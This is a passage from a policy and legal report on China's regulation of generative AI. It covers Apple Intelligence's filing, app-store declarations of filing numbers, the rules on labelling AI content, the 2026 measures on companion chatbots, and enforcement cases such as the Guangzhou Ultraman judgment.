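Thirteen months would be far longer than the two months or more that lawyers describe for an ordinary algorithm filing, though that filing is a much lighter procedure. Apple's nationality and tense relations between China and the United States may have slowed the case. But the CAC announced all seven phone services, five of them from Chinese companies, on the same day. This suggests that the regulator was working out how to handle this kind of product and then cleared the first group together.

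The wait affected companies differently. 林 observed that Chinese brands already offered mature AI features on phones at every price, while Apple could offer none. The Chinese brands' earlier filings for their own models may have covered those features. If so, they could keep selling their AI while the regulator developed a procedure for phones, but a newcomer without a filing had to wait.

### Models that run on the device

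The interim measures are written for providers that run a service and can see and change what it does. A company with a chatbot on its own servers can log a conversation, block an answer, add a keyword to its filter the same day and suspend an account. A model that runs on a phone can generate text offline, so the company may not learn of an illegal answer until somebody posts it.

Running the model on the device makes several duties difficult. A provider must stop illegal output when it discovers it, but it is much less likely to discover output generated on a user's phone. Under the standard, providers should update the keyword list weekly, but updates cannot reach a phone that stays offline or whose owner postpones them. A company could have every phone send back its logs, but users would then lose much of the privacy that makes people want an on-device model.

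The CCID institute, a Chinese research body on industrial policy, raised these problems nine months before the first filings for phones. *端侧大模型安全风险与治理研究* (2025) describes on-device models as local, fast and strong on privacy, but warns that they bring new risks to data, models and algorithms. The institute's examples extend beyond phone assistants to smart-home voice controls and factory equipment. It recommends a mix of law, industry standards, company controls and user education, acknowledging that testing before launch will not be enough.

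Activation is the most promising of the subjects that the national standard covers for on-device models, because the manufacturer usually keeps control of it. Apple showed this by accident in March 2026. According to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*, the features appeared overnight in the settings of iPhones across mainland China and then vanished. Apple could evidently withdraw them from phones it had already sold. A regulator can make use of that power, but it switches off a whole set of features for everyone and can't correct an individual bad answer.

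Officials have also tied the filing to particular kinds of hardware. The July filing covered only phones, and Apple had to add to it in November to get clearance for tablets and laptops, as 第一财经's *“Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板、笔记本电脑两类场景，已完成备案* (2026) reported. There are technical grounds for this, since a laptop may have room for a larger model than a phone, and its owner can inspect and alter the software more easily.

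Read literally, however, the filing's categories leave out Apple's desktop computers, which run macOS, and its headset, which runs visionOS. Alibaba's July statement also promised Qwen on both systems, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026). Apple may need further additions, or officials may interpret "laptop" broadly.

Phones brought into China from abroad are a further difficulty. The Qwen feature will be available on iPhones bought in China, and on others if both the device's location and the owner's Apple account are set to China. A visitor to Shanghai with a phone bought in California and an American account will not get it. The regulator can have a foreign chatbot's website blocked, but any model already on the visitor's phone keeps working, even though no one has filed it in China.

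## App stores and content platforms: Apple's filing checks and the labelling rules

Since November 2026, Apple has required every developer with an app in its mainland China store to declare in App Store Connect, the website for submitting and managing apps, whether the app generates content with AI. If it does, the developer must also give Apple a filing number and supporting documents, and Apple keeps the app out of the mainland store until it has verified them. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reported the change on 17 November.

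### Apple's two declarations

The first declaration covers services such as chatbots, image and video generators, and tools that alter voices or faces, according to Apple's developer help page *View China mainland compliance information*. The second covers features that need a security assessment, including the distribution of AI-generated content and end-to-end encrypted messaging, which only the sender and recipient can read. This is the 2018 assessment, which companies submit through a police website.

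| Situation | What the developer gives Apple |
|---|---|
| The app generates or alters content with AI | Filing number and registered name of the large model or algorithm |
| Another company's technology powers those features | The same, plus an authorisation or usage agreement from the technology's owner |
| The app has features that need a security assessment | A screenshot from the police website showing a pass, and the report with the company's seal |

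The authorisation must name the developer as the authorised party and give the model's registered name and number. The company that issues it must match the owner listed in the CAC's registry. A developer whose homework chatbot runs on ERNIE would therefore need an authorisation from Baidu in its own name. This means Apple will learn which company supplies each app's model, which the CAC's published lists do not show.

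This condition is awkward for a firm that runs DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers. The firm probably has only a general licence, which covers anyone who downloads the model without naming them. Apple makes no exception for open weights, so the firm may need a letter from DeepSeek or a filing for its own version. An app that calls a foreign model has a worse problem if the model's owner is not in the registry.

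Apple accepts either a large-model number or an algorithm number, so a public chatbot with only the ordinary algorithm filing could satisfy Apple's form even if regulators would require the stricter procedure. The help page doesn't mention the "launch number" that products receive after local registration. Developers of those products would presumably enter an algorithm number, or their supplier's model number with the authorisation.

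Developers must provide the information when they submit a new app, and they have until 31 January 2027 to provide it for existing apps. Apple says all existing apps in the mainland store must have completed and verified declarations by then, even if the answer to both questions is no. TechNode describes the deadline more narrowly, as applying to apps covered by the requirements.

The deadline came 75 days after TechNode's report. Lawyers say that even an ordinary algorithm filing can take more than two months, so a developer who had not started filing by mid-November could easily miss the deadline. A rejected document can also cause delays, because Apple reviews the corrected information only when the developer submits the next version of the app. Meanwhile, the app remains available in other countries.

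Developers can also comply by disabling the AI features in mainland China or blocking access to them there, which allows them to answer "No". For a foreign photo-editing app with one AI tool and few Chinese customers, this is much less work than a filing.

### From mass removals to document checks

Since January 2023, Article 13 of the deep synthesis provisions has required app stores to check filings and security assessments. If an app breaks the rules, the store can refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend its service or remove it. By July 2023, major stores had begun checking algorithm filings before listing generative AI apps, according to Zhong Lun Law Firm's *Deciphering The AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part I)* (2023).

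Apple acted much more abruptly, removing more than a hundred apps with ChatGPT-style services from its China store on 1 August 2023, two weeks before the interim measures on generative AI took effect. One was ChatGAi Plus, which had ranked ninth among paid apps (Shen, *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*). Apple told developers that the apps included content illegal in China. In its notice, reproduced in *Apple Pulls 100+ Generative AI Apps from Chinese App Store* (2023), Apple mentioned a licence from the industry ministry and advised developers to seek professional help with the deep synthesis provisions.

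Apple does not appear to have checked filing numbers systematically when it removed the apps. It removed iFlytek's Spark, although the CAC had published a filing for the Spark model in June. iFlytek had filed the model as a technical supporter, so perhaps the consumer app still lacked a provider's filing. But the app returned about 12 hours later, according to TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China’s App Store* (2023), and iFlytek said only that it had updated the app. Baidu's ERNIE Bot, then open only to people with invitation codes, stayed in the store throughout. TechNode also cites a Chinese outlet's report in which a source close to regulators attributed the removals to the way the apps collected and used data.

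Apple had removed far more apps in earlier purges. AppleInsider's *Apple removes over 100 ChatGPT-like apps from China's App Store* (2023) describes three, of about 30,000, 94,000 and 44,000 games, in a dispute over missing licences. Games now need an approval number before Apple will list them in China, and another page of Apple's *App Store Connect Help* sets out similar requirements for books, news and religious content. The new AI declarations extend a routine Apple already uses for other kinds of app.

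Chinese phone makers run their own Android stores. In its guidance for AppGallery, Huawei requires developers of relevant apps to upload the security assessment report and a screenshot showing that the authorities have passed or approved it. The app and company names must match those on both documents. A company may assess itself but may not use another company's report. Huawei's guidance doesn't mention filing numbers, so Zhong Lun's account is the better evidence that Android stores also check them.

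Apple and Huawei both require proof of a passed security assessment. A company assesses itself, but it cannot use a favourable report in the stores until officials have accepted it. The stores' requirement therefore makes the assessment work much more like a permit.

Apple cites newer rules on labelling AI content, rather than Article 13, as the basis for its AI declaration. Those rules require app stores to ask developers whether they offer AI generation and to check their labelling materials. Apple's yes-or-no question fits those rules, but its request for a filing number and name fits Article 13 better, and its help page does not ask for an example of a label. Apple may regard the filing as sufficient evidence of labelling. The filing form that Zhong Lun reproduces includes questions on whether a service attaches visible and hidden labels, though the answers show only what the company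 told the regulator when it filed.

### The labelling rules

The CAC and three other agencies announced the labelling measures on 14 March 2025, and the measures took effect on 1 September, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The Chinese text defines an explicit label as text, sound or a graphic that users can clearly perceive, and an implicit label as information in a file's data that they will not readily notice.

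A company that offers AI generation has to add both an explicit and an implicit label. The explicit label can go at the beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle of a text or audio clip. The implicit label goes into the metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a file. It records the content's AI origin, the service provider and a reference number for the item. When users download or export content, the file must keep its explicit label.

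The technical details are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). For example, a video's opening label must stay on screen for at least two seconds, in lettering at least 5 per cent as high as the frame's shorter side. This standard is compulsory, unlike the one for testing models. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* calls it China's first mandatory national standard on AI, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* says such standards have almost the same authority as laws and regulations.

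Content platforms, such as video apps and social networks, have to check what people upload. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* describes three classes of AI content.

| What the content platform finds | How it marks the post |
|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the content as AI-generated | AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that AI made it | Possibly AI-generated |
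| Neither, but an explicit label or other evidence of AI | Suspected AI-generated |

In each case the platform also writes its classification into the metadata, with its own name or a content number. The second class may seem strange to honest users, because a video that they declare to be AI-generated is labelled only "possibly" so, while a file gets a firm label if its metadata identifies it as AI-generated. The agencies evidently trust a record from the generating tool more than a statement from the person posting, although people can alter metadata too.

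Sources differ on whether platforms must actively search for unlabelled AI content. OCPL writes that platforms "must detect and label" all three classes. But the head of the CAC's network technology bureau, identified as Yu in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, says that to keep costs manageable, the agencies did not make detection mandatory. Yu is the better authority on how the CAC applies its own rule. On Yu's account, a platform must label suspicious content it notices, so checking less carefully reduces how much it has to label.

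Douyin requires creators to declare their use of AI and uses technical tools to find and label suspected AI content they have not declared, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

### One video, from the app to the feed

Suppose a small firm sells a video app that runs on Alibaba's Tongyi Wanxiang model. A user asks the app for a video of a bridge collapsing in a flood, saves the result and posts it on Douyin. Someone else screen-records the video and uploads the copy to Weibo.

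Apple carries out the first checks before anyone makes a video. The firm declares to Apple that its app generates content, and supplies a filing number and Alibaba's authorisation. Apple compares these with the registry and then admits the app to its mainland store.

When the user makes the video, the firm must label the opening frames and write the metadata. Alibaba's duties are less clear. The deep synthesis provisions give technical supporters no labelling duty, but OCPL includes them in the chain. The labelling measures apply to "service providers" under the earlier rules, a term that could cover Alibaba through the API clause in the interim measures. Whatever its own duties, a supplier can make labelling easier for its clients. SenseTime, a large AI developer, has given its partners APIs and documentation for adding labels, Caixin Global reports.

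A user may want a copy of the video without the label on its opening frames. The labelling measures, available in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), let the firm provide one if its user agreement makes clear that the user must then label the video. The firm must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The exception is sensible for film-makers and advertisers, but it moves the labelling duty from a company that regulators can inspect to a user they may not know about.

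On Douyin, the user must declare that AI made the video. Douyin reads the metadata the firm wrote, marks the post as AI-generated and adds its own information to the file. If the metadata is missing, perhaps because the user edited the video in another program, Douyin can still mark it as "possibly AI-generated" based on the user's declaration. If the user also hasn't declared it, the mark depends on Douyin's detection tools or on a label still visible in the video.

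Weibo has the hardest job identifying the video as artificial, because a screen recording is a new file without the firm's metadata and may begin after the opening label has disappeared. If the recording doesn't show Douyin's on-screen notice either, Weibo can rely only on what the new uploader declares and what its own tools detect. Rules against removing or concealing labels apply to everyone, but this uploader may not know that the video is artificial.

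Someone who later investigates the video may have trouble tracing its route. According to Yu, the implicit label keeps information only on the latest platform to spread the content, again to limit costs. If the original file passed through four platforms with its metadata intact, the metadata would still identify the tool that made the video and the fourth platform, but not the second or third.

In Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, says the rules aim to label content throughout its production, spread and use. Zhang thinks the labels can reduce false information without spoiling the user's experience. Labelling works well when the file stays intact and everyone uses mainstream services, which is probably the case for most AI videos, but people who intend to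 deceive can easily get around it. Yu says that since the rules took effect, platforms have moved quickly to comply and there is noticeably less room for disinformation. This is a regulator's assessment of its own policy, so independent measurements would carry more weight.

### The case for using platforms as checkers

Provincial offices cannot monitor the products of several thousand registered organisations every day, but a handful of app stores distribute most of the apps. The stores already know who the developers are, and they examine each new version before releasing it. A compulsory question added to Apple's form reaches every developer in the mainland store within weeks, including firms abroad that have never dealt with a Chinese regulator.

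A store's refusal can also hurt a small developer more than the registry's modest fines, which officials can impose only after they discover a missing filing. A developer whom Apple refuses immediately loses every potential iPhone customer in mainland China. Chinese ministries already use the threat of removal from the store. In its *Communication Message*, Apple warned a developer whom the industry ministry had accused of breaking privacy rules that the ministry would demand the app's removal if the developer did not comply by 20 April 2026.

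A dispute outside China shows that an app store can also change what an AI product does. People had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual deepfakes. Apple threatened to remove the app and approved an update only after xAI had added safeguards, according to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026). Apple did not need to inspect the model's weights or training data to get this result. But it was responding to user complaints about a specific harm, whereas its Chinese declarations concern paperwork.

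Content platforms have a different advantage in that they handle a video when it starts to reach a large audience, whichever tool made it. Even a video from an unfiled foreign generator has to go through Douyin to reach Douyin's users. Reading metadata also takes little work compared with reviewing every upload by hand.

### Over-removal, paper checks and the open web

App stores have good reason to refuse doubtful apps, because listing an illegal app risks trouble with the government, while wrongly refusing a legal one loses only a small commission. The AI declaration Apple requires omits the public-opinion test, so under Apple's published instructions any app that generates images needs a filing number. Apple has in effect adopted the regulators' broad reading of the filing duty, and a developer who disagrees has to persuade Apple rather than an official.

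In 2023, Spark, an app from a large, well-known company, was removed in a sweep and restored within a day. A small developer might wait much longer. The more serious worry is that the same power to remove apps is also used for political censorship. AppCensorship's *Isolation By Design*, a report produced in a project with the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, examines apps removed from Apple's China store that covered politically sensitive subjects, Tibetans and Uyghurs, or LGBTQ+ issues. It does not show that AI checks have been used for censorship, but Apple carries out both kinds of removal in the same store, and outsiders often can't tell why an app was removed.

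Nobody has yet published figures on how many AI apps Apple's new declarations keep out of the store. Such figures would not show the full effect, because an app stays in the store if its developer only switches off an AI feature for mainland users.

Document checks also provide little evidence of how an app behaves. Apple can compare a name and number with the registry, but its instructions describe no test of whether the app uses the filed model. A developer could submit Baidu's authorisation and then send users' questions to another model. The developer would make the switch on its own servers, so it might not need to submit a new version of the app for Apple to review.

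Apple knows that some developers deceive it about what their apps do. In October 2026 it strengthened its rules against apps that hide a harmful feature during review and reveal it after approval, such as "nudification" tools that create sexual images of real people. Apple said in its notice on the change that in the previous year it had kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. The figures don't measure how many dishonest apps got through. According to IT之家, the Tech Transparency Project had found dozens of nudification apps in Apple's store, and the store's search suggestions and advertisements had directed users to some of them.

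App stores can check only the apps they distribute. A chatbot opened in a browser needs no store listing, and Android users can install an app from a file on the developer's website. Article 13 also covers "other application distribution platforms", which could include services such as WeChat that carry mini programs, but the phrase is hard to apply to an ordinary website. A company that fails Apple's check can keep offering the same model on its website until the authorities find the site and act against it.

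## Companion chatbots: how a new rule extends the filing duty

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend, partner or relative. China's first rule written specifically for such services took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC and four other agencies issued it on 10 April, 104 days after the CAC published its draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）* (2025). The law firm City-Yuwa translated the full final text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

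These interim measures on human-like interactive services add safety duties and a new security assessment, but for filing, Article 26 requires providers to follow the 2022 recommendation-algorithm provisions. Sheehan has described the registry as a reusable tool to which regulators can attach each new rule. Companion chatbots are a good test of that claim because the main worry about them is emotional dependence, which has little to do with news feeds or face-swap videos.

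### Companions and ordinary chatbots

Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. The draft covered any emotional interaction. The final text also exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

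That condition makes the exemption uncertain for a homework chatbot that a pupil confides in every night. 张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, reads the measures as applying only to services whose core is meant to build and maintain an emotional relationship. The wording is less generous to companies, because the exemption depends on what the service involves and doesn't mention its purpose. 张 also doubts that regulators can separate companions from other chatbots by type of service, and cites a review of 71 news reports that described 36 mental health crises linked to generative AI chatbots. Exempting general-purpose chatbots would leave out many of the people at risk, but covering them could make almost any popular chatbot count as a companion.

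The measures probably don't cover foreign services. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the text, unlike the measures on generative AI, doesn't mention providers abroad.

### Dependence, crises, minors and training data

A provider may not aim to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or get them addicted. It also may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Officials would struggle to prove a breach of either rule because the measures don't define how much flattery is too much.

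The more concrete duties are modest. The provider must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice if the user shows signs of dependence. It must also remind the user to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, so a person who talks to the chatbot for 90 minutes, five times a day, would never see the reminder. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly, so a character may not try to keep the conversation going.

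If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must offer calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. The final text drops this requirement. This spares small firms the cost of keeping staff on call at all hours, but it may leave a user in danger talking to software.

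Providers must collect contact details for a guardian or emergency contact when users sign up. An adult who confides in an app because they can't talk to family may well give a false number. Providers also have to scan private conversations to detect a crisis, while protecting users' privacy. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, says in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋 and 温, 2026) that one-to-one conversations are especially hard to supervise and that the effect of the measures is still unknown.

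The strictest rule bars minors from using virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. Providers must offer a minors' mode with time limits, and let parents receive risk alerts, block particular characters and limit spending. They must also take effective steps to identify minors. Xue thinks users who pass an age check but behave like children should be checked again. 宋 and 温 describe a 2025 Chinese case in which a chatbot kept sending sexual messages to a girl after she said she was ten.

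The measures largely repeat existing requirements that training data be lawfully sourced, cleaned and labelled. They also bar providers from training models on conversations that contain sensitive personal information without the user's separate consent. The draft required that consent for all conversations. Under the final text, if a user chats about work, an illness and a divorce, the company must separate the sensitive parts from the rest or ask for consent to use the whole conversation.

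| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with exemptions |
| User speaks of suicide | A human takes over and someone calls the contacts | The provider intervenes and calls the contacts |
| Emergency contacts | For minors and elderly users | For users generally |
| Virtual relatives and partners | No imitation of an elderly user's relatives; companions for minors with a guardian's consent | Banned for minors; no such ban for the elderly |
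| Consent to train on conversations | For all conversations | For sensitive personal information |
| After two hours | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Fines set by the measures | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if the breach harms life or health |

### When a provider must assess its service

Under Article 22, a provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to its provincial cyberspace office when:

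- it launches a companion service or adds companion features to another product;
- new technology causes a major change in the service;
- the service has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service poses a risk that may affect national security or the public interest.

The CAC and other agencies can add further triggers, and cyberspace offices at provincial level or above can issue a notice requiring an assessment. The user thresholds are unchanged from the draft and are easier to apply than the 2018 security assessment rules, which refer only to a marked rise in users. A service will usually reach the monthly active user threshold before the registered-user threshold, unless fewer than a tenth of its registered users are active each month.

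A new service already has to do an assessment at launch, so the thresholds in effect require a second one. Article 23 requires the assessment to cover users' ages, how long they spend on the service, how the provider handles crises, and complaints. The second report should be much more useful because a company has almost no evidence on these subjects on launch day but plenty once 100,000 people use the app each month. The measures set no higher threshold, so it is unclear whether growth from 100,000 to ten million users would require another report.

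Older services may not need an assessment for a while. On a plain reading, an app that was already running on 15 July with 50,000 monthly users does not meet the launch or size triggers. It would need an assessment only if it changed, posed a serious risk or received a notice.

The provincial office reviews the reports on paper every year and checks the facts. It can order a company that skipped its assessment to do one, and inspect the company on site. The measures do not require officials to test a companion's behaviour, as they test models in the large-model filing, or to approve the report before launch. But Latham & Watkins advises that companies must complete the assessment before launch. This is safer because Article 25 requires app stores to check both the assessment and the filing, and to act against apps that break the rules.

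### A companion app on Alibaba's model

Suppose a six-person studio in Chengdu builds an app whose character remembers what each user said the day before. The app sends users' messages to Alibaba's Qwen through an API. Qwen is already on file, so the studio doesn't need its own large-model filing.

| Stage | What the studio does | Who receives or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Registers the app as a product that calls Qwen | Sichuan's cyberspace office |
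| Before launch, in practice | Files its algorithm as service provider | The CAC, through the registry |
| At launch | Assesses the companion service and sends in the report | Sichuan's cyberspace office, which shares the information with other departments |
| Listing | Shows its assessment and filing | The app store |
| At 100,000 monthly users | Assesses the service again | Sichuan's cyberspace office |
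| Every year | Answers questions or receives an inspection, if officials want one | Cyberspace authorities, which check both the report and the filing |

If users can publish their own characters or share conversations, the studio may also have to submit the 2018 assessment through the police website. The draft of the companion measures called for an assessment "according to relevant state provisions", the same vague phrase the generative AI measures use. The final text omits the phrase, so the new assessment looks more clearly separate from the 2018 one.

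The studio's app also sends every message to its supplier, Alibaba, but Article 16 forbids a provider to give users' conversations to a third party unless the law allows it or the person concerned has clearly agreed. A lawyer could argue that Alibaba only handles the messages on the studio's behalf. The measures don't address this argument, so asking for consent at sign-up seems wise.

The assessment must also cover how training data was handled, but the studio has trained nothing and would have to ask Alibaba. If Alibaba replaces the version of Qwen behind the API, the character may behave differently. This could be a "major change" that requires a new assessment, but the measures don't oblige Alibaba to warn the studio.

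These are the same gaps that Pi found in the 2023 measures. The companion measures do not mention technical supporters either, and the final text omits even the draft's short definition of a provider. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the unclear position of the regulated companies and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That division would suit this case well, since the studio could be responsible for the character and its users, and Alibaba for how the model responds to someone in distress.

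### One companion among 133 filings

The Cyberspace Administration of China counted one human-like interactive service among the 133 large-model filings of September and October 2026. The studio's app would instead be among the local registrations, which the CAC's notice doesn't break down by type. Other companion chatbots may run on models that their developers filed before July. The single filing is therefore weak evidence of the size of the market.

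Some large companies had also withdrawn products by then. 宋 and 温 report that ByteDance and Alibaba announced that their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, would close user-built agents, the characters and assistants that people set up, on the day the measures took effect. Tencent had removed a similar feature from Yuanbao on 30 June. Xue attributes the closures mainly to the cost of compliance and to uncertain risks, including those from the vague definition of emotional interaction.

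The closures are weak evidence against the filing system itself. Tencent and ByteDance already hold dozens of entries in the registry, so one more would hardly have deterred them. They would have had more reason to fear the duties that follow a launch, since a company that lets users invent characters must watch for dependence and crises in users' conversations with every character. Commercial plans may also have mattered, as Doubao had introduced paid features focused on office work in late June.

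### How reusable the registry is

Sheehan's claim holds up well for the administrative side of the registry. With one short article, the agencies gave companion services a filing procedure, including rules for changes and cancellations. The online system was already running, and app stores already knew how to check a filing. Article 26 also requires cyberspace authorities to check companion providers' filing documents every year, whereas the registry under the 2022 provisions depends mostly on companies to report their own changes.

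Another rule may soon rely on the registry. The CAC's draft rule on digital virtual humans, on which consultation closed in May 2026, would also require security assessments and algorithm filing, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. Pi and colleagues describe the registry as part of a "broader regulatory infrastructure" that regulators have extended step by step, and the two newest rules fit that description.

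Article 26 leaves unclear whether every companion provider must file or only those whose service meets the public-opinion test. It relies on provisions that require filing only from services that meet the test, but it does not repeat the test itself. The test was first written for forums and microblogs and is a poor match for private conversations with a chatbot. Latham & Watkins leans towards the narrower reading, under which only services that meet the test must file, and advises providers that already have to file to consider updating their entries.

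The filing also covers the wrong risks for companion chatbots. None of the seven self-assessment templates is for companions, and the one for generative AI providers has no section on emotional dependence. The agencies had to create a separate assessment for that risk, with its own contents and triggers.

The existing registry saves time once the companion chatbot rule takes effect, because officials and companies can use a working system from the first day. It did not make the rule noticeably quicker to write. The companion measures took 200 days from draft to taking effect, compared with about six months for the recommendation-algorithm provisions.

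This arrangement creates paperwork for companies, though the filing is probably the smaller part of it. The companion measures use the same algorithm filing as the earlier rules, so a provider can keep one entry and update it. Assessments can accumulate, because the new measures supplement rather than replace the older rules, as Latham & Watkins stresses. The Chengdu studio must also run an ethics review system, and separate rules from spring 2026 require expert review of certain high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. If the studio's character has a realistic face and voice, the draft rules on virtual humans could add another assessment.

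Xue calls this approach "slice-style" governance, in which regulators write precise rules for one use of AI at a time. It lets them respond to a specific harm without waiting for a general AI law, and it doesn't cover most office tools. But a product covered by several sets of rules has to satisfy all of them, and a six-person studio has to prepare the same list of documents as Alibaba would. Sichuan's cyberspace office will receive both the studio's registration and its assessment report. The office could accept one set of documents for both, but the measures don't require it to.

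## Unfiled services and the Ultraman judgments: who answers for a breach

In the first half of 2024, a small studio in Chongqing's Nanchuan district offered ChatGPT to Chinese users without a security assessment. Local officials summoned the studio and ordered it to stop, according to Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*. The studio was one of several website operators that the CAC and local authorities punished in those months.

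The studio could hardly have fixed the breach by filing late. Local registration is open only to products that call a filed model, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had blocked use of its technology in mainland China. The only realistic outcome was an order to stop, which Chinese officials directed at the reseller because they had no power over OpenAI.

### Penalties that regulators have published

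Few published penalties are as clearly tied to a missing filing or assessment as the one in the Nanchuan case. Shanghai's cyberspace office made unregistered AI services one of six targets in a campaign that began in late April 2025, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). By June the campaign had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents and penalised more than 1,400 accounts, but these totals include no separate figure for unfiled services.

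That November the same office told local app stores to take down 54 apps and penalised three service sites that had refused to change their practices (MLex, *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown*, 2025). MLex calls the 54 apps "noncompliant", which could mean a missing filing, bad content or both.

| Case | Firm's role | Breach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
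| Nanchuan, Chongqing, first half of 2024 | Offered a foreign model to the public | No security assessment | Summons and order to stop |
| Shanghai, November 2025 | Three sites offering AI services | Refused to amend their practices | Penalties of an unstated kind |
| Rongchang, Chongqing, December 2025 | Ran an AI chat site | No proper security or moderation systems; prohibited output | Order to correct by a deadline; warning to the staff responsible |
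| CAC, April 2026 | Ran the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI | Missing labels on AI content | Inquiries, orders to correct and warnings; penalties for individuals |

The Rongchang case comes from MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) names the three apps in the last row, and China Daily (2026) lists the sanctions. All three apps belong to ByteDance, which is one of the companies with the most entries in the registry, but its filings did not protect it from a penalty for failing to label AI-generated content.

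In every case the firm that dealt with users received the sanction. None of the accounts gives the amount of a fine, and officials mostly seem to have wanted the service changed or closed.

### Which laws supply the fines

The filing rules allow only small fines, at most 100,000 yuan for a missing algorithm filing. The interim measures on generative AI set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers officials to higher-level laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If none of these laws sets a penalty for the breach, officials can issue a warning or public criticism and order a correction. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious.

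Local offices therefore tend to cite the interim measures together with the Cybersecurity Law. Chongqing's regulators did so when they penalised four AI providers, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*. The Cybersecurity Law punishes operators who neglect network security or let prohibited information spread, so the provider of an unfiled chatbot that also produces banned content risks much heavier fines than one that has only failed to file.

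Amendments to that law, in force since 1 January 2026, widened the gap. Previously, officials could fine a firm for failing to stop prohibited information only if it refused to correct the failure or the case was serious, and the maximum fine was 500,000 yuan. They can now fine it at once, up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially grave.

The amendments also added AI to the law by name. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The legal scholar Zou Xuegeng, in an article that Cowhig (2026) translated on a blog about Chinese policy, describes the revision as putting into statute what regulators had learned from the earlier rules on synthetic media and generative AI. The revision gives the CAC's AI rules firmer political backing, but Article 20 is a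 statement of policy that neither requires companies to file their models nor sets a penalty for not filing.

An order to stop may still do more harm than any of these fines, because a studio with one product loses all its income on the day it complies. A fine of 100,000 yuan would be negligible for a company as large as ByteDance.

### The 2026 campaign

By early September 2026, authorities had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, removed over 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts in a national campaign against AI misuse, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

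Xinhua lists the campaign's targets as false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content that infringes minors' rights. Failure to file is not among them, although "unregistered AI services" were a named target in Shanghai the year before. The CAC's published examples are similar: accounts that used swapped faces and voices to pose as public figures, and sites whose AI characters had sexually explicit pictures or dialogue.

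Some of the 2,400 may well have lacked a filing too. During the campaign, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo tightened their vetting of developers and rechecked apps already in their stores, which could easily have revealed missing filing numbers. But the total measures action against harmful content, so it can't be used to estimate how many firms skip the registry.

The campaign also relied heavily on the firms that had filed. According to the regulator, the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training material and output. Officials already knew these companies and could press them directly, whereas they have to find an unfiled site first.

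### Guangzhou: the website that called another firm's model

Administrative penalties provide no remedy to a person whose rights an AI service has infringed, so that person has to sue. The first Chinese judgment on infringing AI output, issued by the Guangzhou Internet Court on 8 February 2024, concerned a firm low in the supply chain.

Ultraman is a giant superhero from a long-running Japanese series. Its owner, Tsuburaya Productions, had given a Shanghai company an exclusive licence in China, including the right to sue. In December 2023 the Shanghai company found that a website, which the court called "Tab", produced recognisable Ultraman pictures on request. KWM's *China’s First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* reports that when a user typed the name alone, the first picture was identical to one of the originals. Asking for Ultraman "with long hair" produced a new picture on the same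 pattern. Users had to pay to generate pictures, according to Beijing East IP's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable Of Copyright Infringement* (2024).

Tab's operator argued that the interim measures did not apply to it because it had not trained the model, only connected its site to a supplier's program. The court disagreed. Article 22 counts a firm that offers generative AI through an API as a provider, so the operator had a provider's duties. The measures' use of one name for everyone in the chain, which Pi criticizes, therefore had consequences in court within six months of the measures taking effect.

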